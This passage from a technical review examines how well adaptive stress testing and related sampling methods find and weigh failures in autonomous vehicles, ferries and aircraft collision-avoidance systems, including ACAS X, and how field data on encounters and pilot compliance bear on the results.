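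There was no known value to compare this estimate with. But at that rate, 100,000 random images would contain about 580 failures, enough to check the estimate to within about 4 percent. That check would have been worth running, because Moss and colleagues say their work supplements the aircraft's certification process.

The method is much harder to use on AST's usual problems, because a grid of 500 by 500 points covers only two inputs and an AST path may have hundreds of disturbances. Practitioners in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, face the same limit with another technique, Markov chains, which they use to estimate failure probabilities. They name the number of dimensions as a key obstacle.

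### What a missed mode costs

Delecki and several co-authors have tried to sample the failure distribution of longer paths directly. In 2023, they used a Markov chain that follows gradients, which measure how a small change in each disturbance would affect the outcome. Computing these gradients requires access to the internals of the system under test, which AST doesn't need. They compared this method with random sampling and with a Markov chain without gradients, but not with AST.

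On the crosswalk problem, both baselines found only collisions in which sensor noise misled the car. The gradient method also found collisions in which the pedestrian changes course, including the familiar case of a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. On the inverted pendulum problem, it found many falls in both directions and showed that the neural network controller was weaker on one side.

To reach separate modes, the experiments used 10 to 30 chains with different starting points. For a lunar lander, these points came from first optimising the path's density. AST could also supply them. But if the chains can't cross between modes, the number of samples in each mode depends on how many chains started there, so the method may find every mode and still misestimate each one's share of the total failure probability.

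Their 2024 work on importance sampling measured what such errors do to a failure probability. It uses a neural network that chooses how to alter the disturbances according to the current state, and it trains that network on failing and nearly failing paths. One baseline, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous runs so far. Another came from Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, who trained reinforcement learning to estimate failure probabilities instead of finding the most likely failure. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial. The average errors over ten trials were:

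| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Corso and colleagues | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| State-dependent sampling | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method sampled only one direction. Its estimate of the failure probability was on average 54 percent too low, about the error expected from missing one of two equally likely modes. The spread between trials was only 5 percentage points, so rerunning the method ten times to check the result would have made a tester more confident in the wrong estimate.

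The reference values in this comparison come from 10 million random runs. Those runs produced only about 200 failures for the pendulum, so its reference value is uncertain by about 7 percent, and the best method's 6 percent error can't be distinguished from zero.

Later experiments used far larger reference sets of random failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) simulated a self-driving car at a junction where another car arrives from one of four directions. For the rarest kind of collision, collecting 1,028 failures took 707 million random simulations. The diffusion model, which handles varying starting positions, covered 78 to 90 percent of the random failures for three directions but only 43 percent for the fourth. The cross-entropy method found no failures for one direction and covered 24 to 48 percent for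 the other three.

The paper describes coverage as high in every scenario, which overstates the 43 percent result. It has no AST baseline either. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) compressed the four models into much faster ones, whose density and coverage stayed close to those of the originals for three of the directions.

### A commercial truck

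Unlike most of these systems, commercial driving software is usually too complex to simulate millions of times. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues worked with Torc Robotics to test a self-driving truck's planning software. In the main scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the vehicle's position.

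| Method | Test runs | Runs that crashed | Average log-density | Computing cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

AST found crashes far more efficiently, but it did badly at its defining task of finding the most likely failure. That failure should have a higher density than typical failures, but AST's paths had a much lower one. The totals stop at the collision, so they aren't strictly comparable between paths of different lengths, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain. Warner and colleagues found that the AST agent pushed the perceived position to the right before the collision, although only a push to the left was necessary.

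The fixed penalty for safe runs may be partly responsible, since a large penalty can steer the agent away from the most likely failure. When the penalty was raised from 1,000 to 10,000, the crash rate rose from 72 to 96 percent, but the average log-density fell from −2,124 to −5,360.

AST was still useful for diagnosis. Warner and colleagues reduced 300 AST crashes to three typical noise patterns, which reproduced crashes in every scenario they tried. The share of the truck's failures that these patterns represent is unknown, because the random runs produced no failures to compare them with and the diffusion model produced only nine crashes in its test runs. Warner and colleagues attribute five of those nine to the planner and judge the other four unavoidable.

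Even an accurate estimate for the truck would depend on assumed sensor noise. Warner and colleagues chose the noise level as an upper limit that the sensors should meet, rather than measuring it. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet this limit should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests, but this doesn't hold if real errors persist over time. If errors are independent at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the probability that they average at least half a metre to the left over 50 steps is about 1 in 5,000. A slightly misaligned sensor could produce that average error on every trip without exceeding the limit.

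## Expert review of failures in aircraft and ferry systems

When testers can't collect enough random failures to measure what a path represents, an expert on the system can still judge whether the path would ever happen. Most AST studies of aircraft and ships rely on this judgement. The best documented of these studies is the first, which tested a new collision-avoidance system for airliners.

### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

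Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace. Lee and colleagues were on the team that validated ACAS X. The FAA gave them prototypes as compiled software, which they could run but not inspect.

Each simulated encounter lasts up to 50 seconds, and every aircraft carries the same system. The sensors have no noise. Pilots follow every instruction perfectly, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later ones after three. The search therefore controls only what the pilots do on their own, such as how sharply they turn and, until they respond to an instruction, how fast they climb or descend.

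For encounters between two aircraft, the researchers drew the starting positions, speeds and headings from the statistical model fitted to radar data. For encounters between three, they spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle, heading for the centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds. They drew 100 starting arrangements of each kind and ran a separate tree search from each, with 2,000 simulated runs per search for two aircraft and 1,000 for three.

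The searches found an NMAC from 18 of the 100 two-aircraft starting arrangements and 25 of the 100 three-aircraft ones. These are not failure rates, because the arrangements were chosen as likely to lead to trouble and a search succeeds if a single run out of thousands ends in an NMAC. Among six million random encounters with a later prototype, about one in 5,700 ended in an NMAC.

### Densities and judgements

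Lee and colleagues sorted the NMACs by hand into groups with a common cause, and discussed some of them with the ACAS X developers. They give the probability density of one example from several of the groups, which makes it possible to set the search's score beside the human verdict:

| Encounter | Time of NMAC | Density | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft cross in altitude while a pilot is waiting to respond | 36 s | $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ | None on this example's frequency |
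| One aircraft turns fast while the other descends fast | 48 s | $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$ | Operationally very unlikely |
| Three aircraft receive conflicting coordination messages | 38 s | $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | Very rare but important |
| One of three aircraft is trapped between the others | 39 s | $1.0 \times 10^{-16}$ | Extremely rare, perhaps unsolvable |

The densities in the first two rows don't necessarily conflict with the reviewers' judgment, although the fast turn, which they called very unlikely, has 12 times the density of the altitude crossing. The paths differ in length by 12 steps, so their densities are in different units and can't strictly be compared. AST's objective also scores only what happens after the start, and leaves out how often aircraft get into the starting arrangement. Even if the units matched, the altitude crossing would be about eight times as likely as the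 fast turn if the fast turn's starting arrangement were 100 times rarer than the altitude crossing's.

The assessment of the fast turn also changed between publications. In 2015, Lee and colleagues described the same encounter, with the same density, and attributed it to the turn, which was about 1.5 times the standard rate. The later article adds that the other aircraft was also descending fast and that this combination is operationally very unlikely. Neither publication explains why the encounter was re-examined.

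The three-aircraft cases make a fairer comparison because their lengths differ by only one second. The coordination failure has about six billion times the density of the trapped-aircraft case, and the reviewers took it much more seriously. In 2015 they called the trapped aircraft "somewhat unfair as a test case". This is the clearest example of density agreeing with the reviewers' judgement. But both cases took their starting positions from an artificial circle, so neither density reflects how often three airliners converge on one point.

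The coordination failure comes from a real weakness in the design. When two aircraft are in conflict, their systems exchange messages to coordinate which will climb and which will descend. With three aircraft, the messages still pass between pairs, so one aircraft can receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally that aircraft stays level and the others fly around it. In the encounters that AST found, all three received contradictory messages at once. Their systems then issued instructions to follow the same vertical rate, and following them brought the aircraft together with no vertical separation.

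The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The finding was therefore of little value as a discovery, but it is more useful as evidence about AST, because the search, with no information about where to look, found a flaw that experts had independently judged important. However, this is only one flaw, and Lee and colleagues don't list the others the developers knew about, so there is no way to work out what share of them the search would have found.

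The reviewers' most useful contribution may have been to criticise the simulator. In several NMACs, two aircraft flew level at different altitudes until one suddenly accelerated towards the other just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the effect of traffic alerts. The real system issues an alert well before it issues an instruction, and a pilot who knows about the other aircraft is unlikely to manoeuvre towards it. An expert could identify this error and its direction by looking at a few failures, but estimating its size would take data on what pilots do after an alert.

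The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier whenever a sudden manoeuvre would be dangerous. That would also have produced more alerts in ordinary traffic, so Lee and colleagues left the designers to decide whether the change was worthwhile. A designer who trusted the simulated probabilities might have accepted many unnecessary alerts to guard against manoeuvres that pilots rarely make.

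In another group of NMACs, the pilot first manoeuvred hard against the instruction and then obeyed it. This happens partly because the simulated pilot doesn't respond to an instruction for the first five seconds, and the search controls how the pilot flies during that time. Lee and colleagues note that pilots don't normally fly like this and that ACAS X resolved most such cases anyway.

### ACAS X against TCAS

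A new system can be safer overall and still fail in cases where the old one would have avoided failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues changed the search to look for these cases in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They ran two copies of the simulator, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, using the same random seeds for both. The reward is higher when the ACAS X copy ends in a near mid-air collision, the TCAS copy stays far from one, and both paths are likely.

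They also added a strong penalty for paths on which a pilot accelerates heavily against an instruction, because the ACAS X team already knew about those failures and wanted "more interesting scenarios". This is a sensible way to use a limited number of searches, but it means the result is no longer the most likely failure under the disturbance model.

The researchers searched from 2,700 two-aircraft starts at three hours each, almost a year of processor time. They kept the ten best paths from each start, or 27,000 in all. Lee and colleagues later ran the search in the other direction, looking for encounters in which TCAS fails and ACAS X does not:

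| System that fails | Paths kept | Paths with an NMAC | Starts they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X only | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS only | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues call it reassuring that TCAS produced 39 percent more NMACs than ACAS X, because ACAS X also performed better in large random simulations. In three sets of random encounters, an NMAC was 17 to 54 percent less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS.

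The agreement is weaker than it looks. Several of the ten best paths from one start may be nearly identical, so the number of starts is a better guide than the number of paths. If a search were equally likely to succeed against either system, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 39 would occur about 22 percent of the time, even if every path were independent.

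The two kinds of study do measure related things. Encounters in which both systems fail cancel out when one failure probability is subtracted from the other:

$$P(\text{TCAS fails}) - P(\text{ACAS X fails}) = P(\text{only TCAS fails}) - P(\text{only ACAS X fails})$$

The search looks for the events on the right-hand side, but it counts the starts from which it can reach such an event, regardless of how probable the event is. Suppose one system fails from 22 starts with a probability of one in a billion each, and another fails from 10 starts with a probability of one in a thousand each. The second system is far more dangerous, but this count would rate it as safer.

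There were also only two possible directions, so the searches had a 50% chance of agreeing with the random simulations by luck. The searches took their starting conditions from the same radar-based model as one of the sets of random encounters, so agreement between them can't reveal an error in that model. The comparison is a weak check that the search isn't badly biased towards one system, but it doesn't show that the NMACs the search found are typical.

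The individual encounters are more informative than the totals. In one, an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X warns too late to prevent an NMAC, whereas TCAS avoids one by warning both pilots earlier. ACAS X was designed to alert less often, and in one large set of simulated encounters it issued about half as many alerts as TCAS. This encounter shows that a system designed this way can wait too long to warn pilots. In some TCAS failures, TCAS reverses its instruction around the time the aircraft cross in altitude, and the pilots respond a few seconds late and fly back towards each other. Lee and colleagues suspect that TCAS's cruder estimate of the other aircraft's vertical speed contributes to these failures. Engineers can use an explanation like this without knowing how often the failure occurs.

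Lee and colleagues examined the NMACs in which only ACAS X failed and confirmed that all of them were operationally rare. The densities of their three published examples are $1.7 \times 10^{-19}$, $4.3 \times 10^{-11}$ and $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$. The highest is more than a thousand trillion times the lowest, yet the verdict is much the same for all three. Either the densities are poor guides to operational frequency, or "rare" is too coarse to distinguish between the examples, or both.

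In the middle example, the aircraft begin by heading away from each other while turning towards each other, and they end in an NMAC without any vertical manoeuvre. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear how the aircraft could have got into those positions. The researchers draw each starting state before the search begins, and the search can't change it, so a path can be very likely given its start even if the start hardly ever occurs. Adding the log-density of the starting state to the score would help if the model of starting states is realistic. Starting the simulation a minute earlier would be a more direct test, because the aircraft would have to reach those positions by ordinary flying.

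The researchers reported their results to the ACAS X team. They write that the work contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018 as the replacement for TCAS. They don't identify any change to the software that these failures prompted. The first study found 18 NMACs using version 0.8.5, and the later comparison with TCAS used version 0.10.3. Replaying the 18 NMACs on version 0.10.3 would have been a simple way to see how many had been fixed by then, though not why.

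### A flight management system

Moss and colleagues tested a trajectory predictor, the part of a flight management system that supplies the autopilot with a path. Three of the six authors worked for GE, which also supported the research. The system was a commercial product still in development, so engineers could act on the results.

Those engineers already looked for failures by running the predictor on routes from a database of real airways, departures and arrivals. Moss and colleagues sampled 5,000 of these routes for comparison and found no failures. Converting the published scores back into feet gives a largest error of about 0.16 feet (two inches), far below the 10 feet that counts as a failure.

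By contrast, 5 of 5,000 random routes from the simulator failed. If real routes failed at the same rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 5,000 of them would be under 1 percent. The simulator's routes are therefore harder for the predictor than real ones, even without AST.

The likely reason is the disturbance model. The distribution of winds came from weather data, but a domain expert chose the distribution of waypoints, so expert judgement affected the results before anyone looked at a failure. The distance from one waypoint to the next is normally distributed with a mean of 50 nautical miles and what appears to be a standard deviation of 30. Taken literally, this gives a negative distance for about one waypoint in twenty. It also allows two consecutive waypoints to coincide, as they did in many of the AST failures. Moss and colleagues describe this as "possible, but unlikely" under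 their distributions.

Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, adds that identical waypoints don't always cause a failure, because the surrounding waypoints also matter. Some failures that only AST found involve waypoints that are close together but not identical. In one, the waypoints are 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn runs about 3 nautical miles past where it should end.

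These failures don't seem to represent anything that happens on published routes, but they may still have been worth finding. A dispatcher's typing error or a faulty database update could put two waypoints in nearly the same place, and a check that rejects such pairs would probably be easy to add. The existing tests probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they used only properly designed routes.

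Moss and colleagues tested the predictor on its own, so their tests don't show whether a bad prediction would endanger an aircraft. To find out, they would have had to replay the failure through the complete flight management system, with models of the guidance, the controls and the aircraft's motion. The guidance software might or might not follow a turn that overshoots by 3 miles.

Moss gave engineers input files that reproduce each failure. He reports that the method was in use for confidence testing during development, but the published accounts don't describe a particular repair. Judgement also affected which failures the search looked for. Moss tried three other definitions of failure, one of which flagged any angle of more than 0.001 radians (about a twentieth of a degree) where a straight segment meets a turn. After analysing the results, he concluded that these definitions were inadequate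 and kept the one based on the length of the turn.

### An autonomous ferry

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) have applied AST to milliAmpere2, a small autonomous passenger ferry. *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) tests the software that keeps the ferry clear of other vessels. The search steers another vessel, and a run counts as a failure if the two vessels collide.

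Most of the first collisions were not the ferry's fault, which made them less useful to its developers. Corso and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with pedestrians who walked into stopped cars. The ferry researchers then modified the search, producing four versions of the search problem. These changes led to more relevant failures, which suggests that the reviewers objected more to the original definition of failure than to reinforcement learning.

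They also grouped the failures by computer instead of by hand, using a form of k-means clustering with dynamic time warping. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses time so that two similar manoeuvres match even if one happens later or more slowly. This makes the grouping repeatable, which manual sorting often isn't. But the method groups collisions by the shape of their tracks, and similar tracks can have different causes. A ferry that sees another vessel too late might follow almost the same course as one that sees it in time but chooses the wrong manoeuvre. Someone still has to examine each group to work out what went wrong.

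Lytskjold and Mengshoel describe a failure in *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing* that is easier to blame on the ferry's own systems. In their detailed simulator, the search controls the delay in the ferry's information about another vessel. The other vessel turns sharply, and a long delay hides the turn from the ferry. When the delay shrinks, the ferry sees the vessel and stops. When the delay grows again, the ferry miscalculates the zones it should avoid and speeds up. By the time the danger is clear, the ferry has too much momentum to stop, and the vessels collide.

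A developer could address this, for example by making the software treat an old position as uncertain, or by stopping the ferry from speeding up when its information suddenly becomes less recent. Whether a fix is needed depends on how real sensor delays behave. A delay that grows, shrinks and grows again in step with another vessel's turn could be an ordinary fault in a tracking system or something only an adversary would produce. Lytskjold and Mengshoel interpret the scenario themselves and present it as one example of an important class. They report no outside review, no measurements of real delays and no repair.

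Their paper is mainly about speed, and it shows why ferry studies tend to discuss only a handful of scenarios. One run of the detailed simulator takes about a second, around 450 times as long as a run of their simple one. The simple simulator was fast enough to count failures over 1.8 million runs per search method, but those failures are less realistic because the tested vessel sails in a straight line and doesn't try to avoid anything.

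*Adaptive Stress Testing of Situational Awareness for an Autonomous Passenger Ferry* is a thesis on the part of a ferry's software that detects and tracks its surroundings. It calls the results promising but says that the method's ability to find unforeseen failures still needs evaluation, as does the design of general measures for that purpose. The work is relevant to Zeabuz, a start-up from NTNU that aims to deploy autonomous passenger ferries in cities and has to argue that they are safe.

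### Expert judgement as evidence

In these studies, reviewers were good at tasks that don't require estimating a probability. They explained mechanisms, recognised collisions that the tested system couldn't have prevented, noticed that the simulator lacked traffic alerts, and saw that a fix for one rare failure would cause more unnecessary alerts. An automated score would have missed most of this. If the purpose of AST is to give engineers a short list of things to think about, expert review is a reasonable way to judge whether it succeeds.

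Frequency is much harder for experts to judge by inspection. An expert who has studied ten thousand real encounters has probably never seen an event that happens once in a million. That expert has no experience to help distinguish it from one that happens once in a billion, even though a safety case may depend on the difference.

The rarity ratings also raise a doubt about AST, which is meant to find the most likely failures. The reviewers called most of the ACAS X failures rare, very rare or extremely rare. A good explanation is that ACAS X is so safe that even its most likely remaining failure is rare, but the reviewers would have given the same ratings if the search had found unusual failures and missed more common ones. To tell these explanations apart, they would have needed to see failures from another source as well.

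None of the studies describes a formal review procedure. Lee and colleagues don't say how many people judged the encounters, what written criteria they used or how often they disagreed. They published the densities alongside the verdicts, and nothing suggests that the reviewers judged the encounters without knowing the densities. They also don't say how many of the 18 two-aircraft NMACs fell into each group, so readers can't tell whether sudden manoeuvres, for example, accounted for two of them or ten.

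The reviewers were also close to the systems and to the method. Kochenderfer co-wrote all three ACAS X papers and the flight-management study. He was also lead author on the 2012 article that the ACAS X papers cite for the system's design. The FAA, which was developing ACAS X, helped to fund the tests. Mengshoel co-wrote the ACAS X papers and later worked on the ferry, including in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, written with Vatle and Eriksen. This closeness had advantages, since outsiders would not have had the prototype and might not have known about the traffic alerts. But designers may be too quick to dismiss their system's failures as freak events or to see their own test's results as interesting.

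A blind review would address many of these problems with modest effort. Researchers could mix failures from AST with failures from random simulation and reconstructions of real incidents, remove the densities and labels, and ask pilots and controllers from outside the project to rate each one for plausibility, severity and avoidability. The average ratings would mean little if the raters disagreed widely, but agreement that the AST failures were as plausible as the real incidents would be much stronger support than any of these studies offers.

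Expert review, however thorough, covers only the failures that AST finds, and some kinds of failure could not have appeared. The simulated ACAS X sensors had no noise, so the search couldn't find an NMAC caused by a faulty altitude reading. The three-aircraft searches found no failures involving fast turns, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the artificial circle of starting positions.

Testers can estimate the number of missed flaws if they have a separate list of known ones. Suppose the developers know of 10 flaws and AST finds 6, of which 4 are on the developers' list. AST has found 40 percent of the known flaws. If it finds unknown flaws at the same rate, there are about 15 flaws in total, and 3 of them are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals. The true number of flaws is probably higher, because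 flaws that are hard for developers to notice may also be hard for AST to find. For ACAS X, the published overlap is one flaw, the coordination failure, and the length of the developers' list is unknown.

A much better comparison was probably available from the large random simulations in which ACAS X did better than TCAS, because they also produced NMACs. If every encounter had equal weight, the published rates imply about 1,040 NMACs with ACAS X in one set of six million encounters and about 27,000 in another set of 75 million. Reviewers could have sorted a thousand of these by cause, using the same groups as for the AST failures. That would have shown what share of simulated NMACs involved an altitude crossing during a pilot's delay, and whether any common cause was missing from the AST results.

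## Checking the disturbance model against field data

Sorting the NMACs from random simulation would show whether AST's failures are typical of the simulator, but not whether they are typical of real flights. Both methods use the same disturbance model, so if sudden climbs are too rare in that model, both will find too few of them.

Errors in the disturbance model affect AST more than random simulation. Random simulation averages over many runs, so some of the errors cancel out. AST keeps the failing path with the highest score, so it tends to pick disturbances whose likelihood the model overestimates.

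Modellers usually check a statistical model by measuring how well it predicts held-out data, which they didn't use to fit it. A model can score well overall and still have serious faults. It may get extreme disturbances wrong, treat successive disturbances as unrelated, or leave out how people react to the system under test.

### How small errors change the ranking

Suppose a tester models gusts with a standard normal distribution, but real gusts have a standard deviation of 1.25. The error grows quickly with the size of the gust:

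| Size of gust | True density divided by modelled density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 72 |

The disturbance model seems about right for everyday gusts, but the actual probability density of a gust of 4 is 14 times the model's value. For a failure that needs three such gusts, the actual density is almost 3,000 times the model's value.

If the tester makes the same 25 percent error in the standard deviation of every disturbance, paths of equal length keep their likelihood ranking. The ranking can change if the error affects only one kind of disturbance. Suppose one failure needs a gust of 4 and another needs a sensor error of 3.5. With both standard deviations set to 1, the sensor failure has 6.5 times the density of the gust failure. If the true standard deviation of the gusts is 1.25, the gust failure has 2.2 times the density of the sensor failure, and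 engineers who relied on the original ranking have been looking at the wrong component.

About 200 observations would usually expose this error, because they give the standard deviation to within about 5 percent. But this requires gusts to be normally distributed even in the tails. Suppose instead that 99 percent of gusts follow the standard normal distribution and 1 percent, during squalls, have a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is only 1.04, yet the probability density at a gust of 5 is more than 200 times that in the standard normal model. Five hundred observations would include about one gust beyond 4 in either direction, and an analyst might well discard it as a bad reading.

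Such a fault would barely change the overall score on held-out data. If one disturbance in 10,000 is extreme, and the model understates their density 14-fold, the average log-density falls by only 0.00026. Small errors about ordinary disturbances would easily outweigh that drop. Modellers therefore have to count the extremes separately, but the extremes, on which rare failures depend most, are also where data are scarcest. To see about ten instances of an event that happens once in a million observations, modellers need ten million observations.

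Errors about dependence over time can be even larger. The next table compares two paths of ten standard normal disturbances, giving each path's density as a fraction of the highest possible density:

| Path | Disturbances independent | Every pair correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten disturbances of 1 | 0.007 | 0.54 |
| One disturbance of 3 and nine of 0 | 0.011 | 0.0000000015 |

A search that treats the disturbances as independent ranks the isolated spike slightly above the steady drift. If the disturbances are correlated, the drift has about 360 million times the probability density of the spike.

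Weak correlations also matter when a path is long. In discussing random sampling, Lipkis and Agogino warn that neglecting a small correlation between steps can make a real failure mode undiscoverable. Suppose a system fails when 50 standard normal disturbances average at least 0.7. This happens about once in 2.7 million runs if the disturbances are independent, but about once in 48 runs if every pair has a correlation of just 0.1.

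Correlations are easier to check than tails because they show up in ordinary data. An hour of sensor recordings can show whether errors persist from one second to the next, although errors in extreme conditions may persist for more or less time than usual.

### An encounter model built from radar data

The ACAS X tests had a much better disturbance model than most AST studies. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built it for the FAA. The team collected nine months of data from more than 120 US radars, covering about 24 million flight hours. Software picked out pairs of aircraft that came close enough to risk a collision. After removing formation flights, approaches to parallel runways and other unsuitable cases, the team had 411,867 encounters.

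The model consists of two Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probability tables in which the chances for one variable depend on the values of others. The first sets up the encounter, including the altitude, the speeds and the angle at which the aircraft approach each other. The second updates each aircraft's turn rate and vertical rate every second, given their current values, so an aircraft that is climbing tends to keep climbing. This avoids the crudest form of the independence error, although each update depends only on the current second.

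Kochenderfer and colleagues checked the model on two features that it doesn't explicitly include:

| Type of encounter | Radar data | 10,000 generated encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft cross in altitude | 12.46% | 11.42% |
| Aircraft close on each other slowly | 0.34% | 0.56% |

These features are sensible choices because TCAS handles altitude crossings differently and works less well when aircraft close slowly. Kochenderfer and colleagues take the results as a sign that the model is realistic. The model matches the data well on the common feature but generates the rarer one about 65 percent too often, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison also relies on the same radar data used to build the model. Fitting the model to six months of data and testing it on the other three would have been a more demanding check.

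They also show that the model's probabilities had stabilized by the end of the data, since the last additions changed none of them by more than 0.0001. That is reassuring for a probability of 0.1, but for a probability of 0.00001, an error of 0.0001 would be ten times the probability itself.

The model's probabilities for extreme values depend largely on conventions. Kochenderfer and colleagues removed radar points that implied a vertical rate above 5,000 feet per minute, since many such points are errors. They sorted the remaining rates into ranges, the highest of which starts at 3,000 feet per minute, and the model samples uniformly within each range. A climb of 4,900 feet per minute is therefore as likely as one of 3,100, so AST does not favor the gentler climb. In one of the failures that occurred only with ACAS X, an aircraft climbed at more than 80 feet per second, or 4,800 feet per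 minute, which is in this top range.

Another convention is to add 1 to every count, so that nothing has a probability of exactly zero. This hardly matters where data are plentiful. But suppose a combination of turn rate, vertical rate and altitude occurred only 10 times. There are nine ranges for the next vertical rate, so each range that never followed this combination still gets a probability of 1 in 19, or about 5 percent. A search for likely failures could therefore steer an aircraft into a rarely observed state, from which the model makes violent manoeuvres relatively probable.

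The radars report altitude only to the nearest 100 feet, so Kochenderfer and colleagues smoothed each altitude track using a weighted average with a standard deviation of 15 seconds. This would reduce the peak rate of a ten-second climb at 3,000 feet per minute to roughly 800. The smoothing therefore probably makes the sudden manoeuvres in several ACAS X failures less likely than they should be, whereas the missing traffic alerts made them too likely. Without finer data, it is hard to say which error is larger.

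The recordings also include manoeuvres that pilots made in response to TCAS advisories. Kochenderfer and colleagues couldn't identify these manoeuvres but expected the resulting bias to be small. When a test of ACAS X later uses the model to simulate what pilots intend to do on their own, some of the simulated manoeuvres may really be evasive ones.

Some later work describes where models of this kind don't apply. *Correlated Bayesian Model of Aircraft Encounters in the Terminal Area* notes that none of the existing encounter models represented the structure of traffic near airports, such as the circuit that aircraft fly before landing. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) examines related models for aircraft that air traffic control is not separating. It notes that low-altitude coverage varies widely by place and time, and that the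 model based on ground radar doesn't extend below 500 feet above the ground.

Aircraft are changing as well. The 2008 data contain few if any drones, and Kochenderfer and colleagues advise special care when applying the model to them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes newer types, such as electric aircraft that take off vertically, which can hover or change speed much more easily than conventional aircraft. The 2008 model gives each aircraft a constant acceleration for the whole encounter, so it can't represent one that stops in mid-air.

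A more demanding check would compare simulated and recorded outcomes. In large simulations based on this model, about 1 encounter in 4,600 ended in an NMAC when the aircraft carried TCAS. At that rate, the 411,867 recorded encounters should include about 90. Researchers could count the NMACs in the recordings, allowing for coarse altitude reports, variation in real equipment, and the fact that real pilots often see each other. They couldn't check collisions the same way, because Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet transport at about one per 650 million flight hours, and the 24 million hours of recordings would probably contain none.

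### What pilots do when an alert sounds

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, perfectly obedient pilots start to respond five seconds after the first instruction, which is the delay TCAS allows for. Radar recordings of real alerts show that pilots respond quite differently.

Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 US encounters in which the first TCAS instruction was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. This threshold is generous, since the instruction is for 1,500 feet per minute.

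| Encounters | Pilots who complied |
|---|---|
| All | 56% |
| Excluding approaches to parallel runways | 62% |
| – told to climb | 58% |
| – told to descend | 69% |
| – told to reverse a climb or descent | 47% |

These figures are far below 100 percent, although ignoring an instruction isn't always dangerous. Pilots may disregard one if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they can stay clear of it, and TCAS often issues instructions to aircraft that are already safely separated.

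This difference can greatly affect which failures AST finds. If the search also varied whether each pilot obeys, with a 62 percent chance that they do, ignoring an instruction would lower a path's log-probability by only 0.49 more than obeying it. That is about as much as a single disturbance of one standard deviation. The most likely NMAC would then probably involve a pilot who ignores an instruction, and the ACAS X searches could not have returned such a case.

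Perfect compliance is a defensible assumption when searching for flaws in the software's logic, because failures caused by disobedient pilots might otherwise dominate the results, but it is a poor one when searching for the most likely NMAC in service. Designers also have some influence over compliance. Londner and Moss point out that when pilots are more likely to follow an instruction to descend, descending may be the safer choice even if climbing would work better in theory.

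Using the average compliance rate for every encounter can still underestimate the risk. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model under two assumptions about pilots. In the first, every pilot had a 66 percent chance of complying. In the second, the chance still averaged 66 percent but varied by encounter, and compliance tended to be lowest where it would have helped most. The risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with TCAS divided by the probability without it, was 21 percent higher under the second assumption when both aircraft carried TCAS and 11 percent higher when only one did.

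Some of that pattern may come from the data. The simulated encounters in which compliance would help most were typically head-on and certain to need a response, but the model matched them with recorded encounters that included routine procedures in which the pilots could probably see each other. Where no recorded encounters matched, the model set compliance to 50 percent.

European pilots seem to comply no more often. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, assessed radar data from nine million flight hours and classified only 38 percent of instructions as followed and 58 percent as either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. These shares depend on the scoring method. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* compares two methods, one of which finds significantly fewer pilots who don't respond or who go the wrong way, and suggests that onboard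 recordings may be needed to choose between them.

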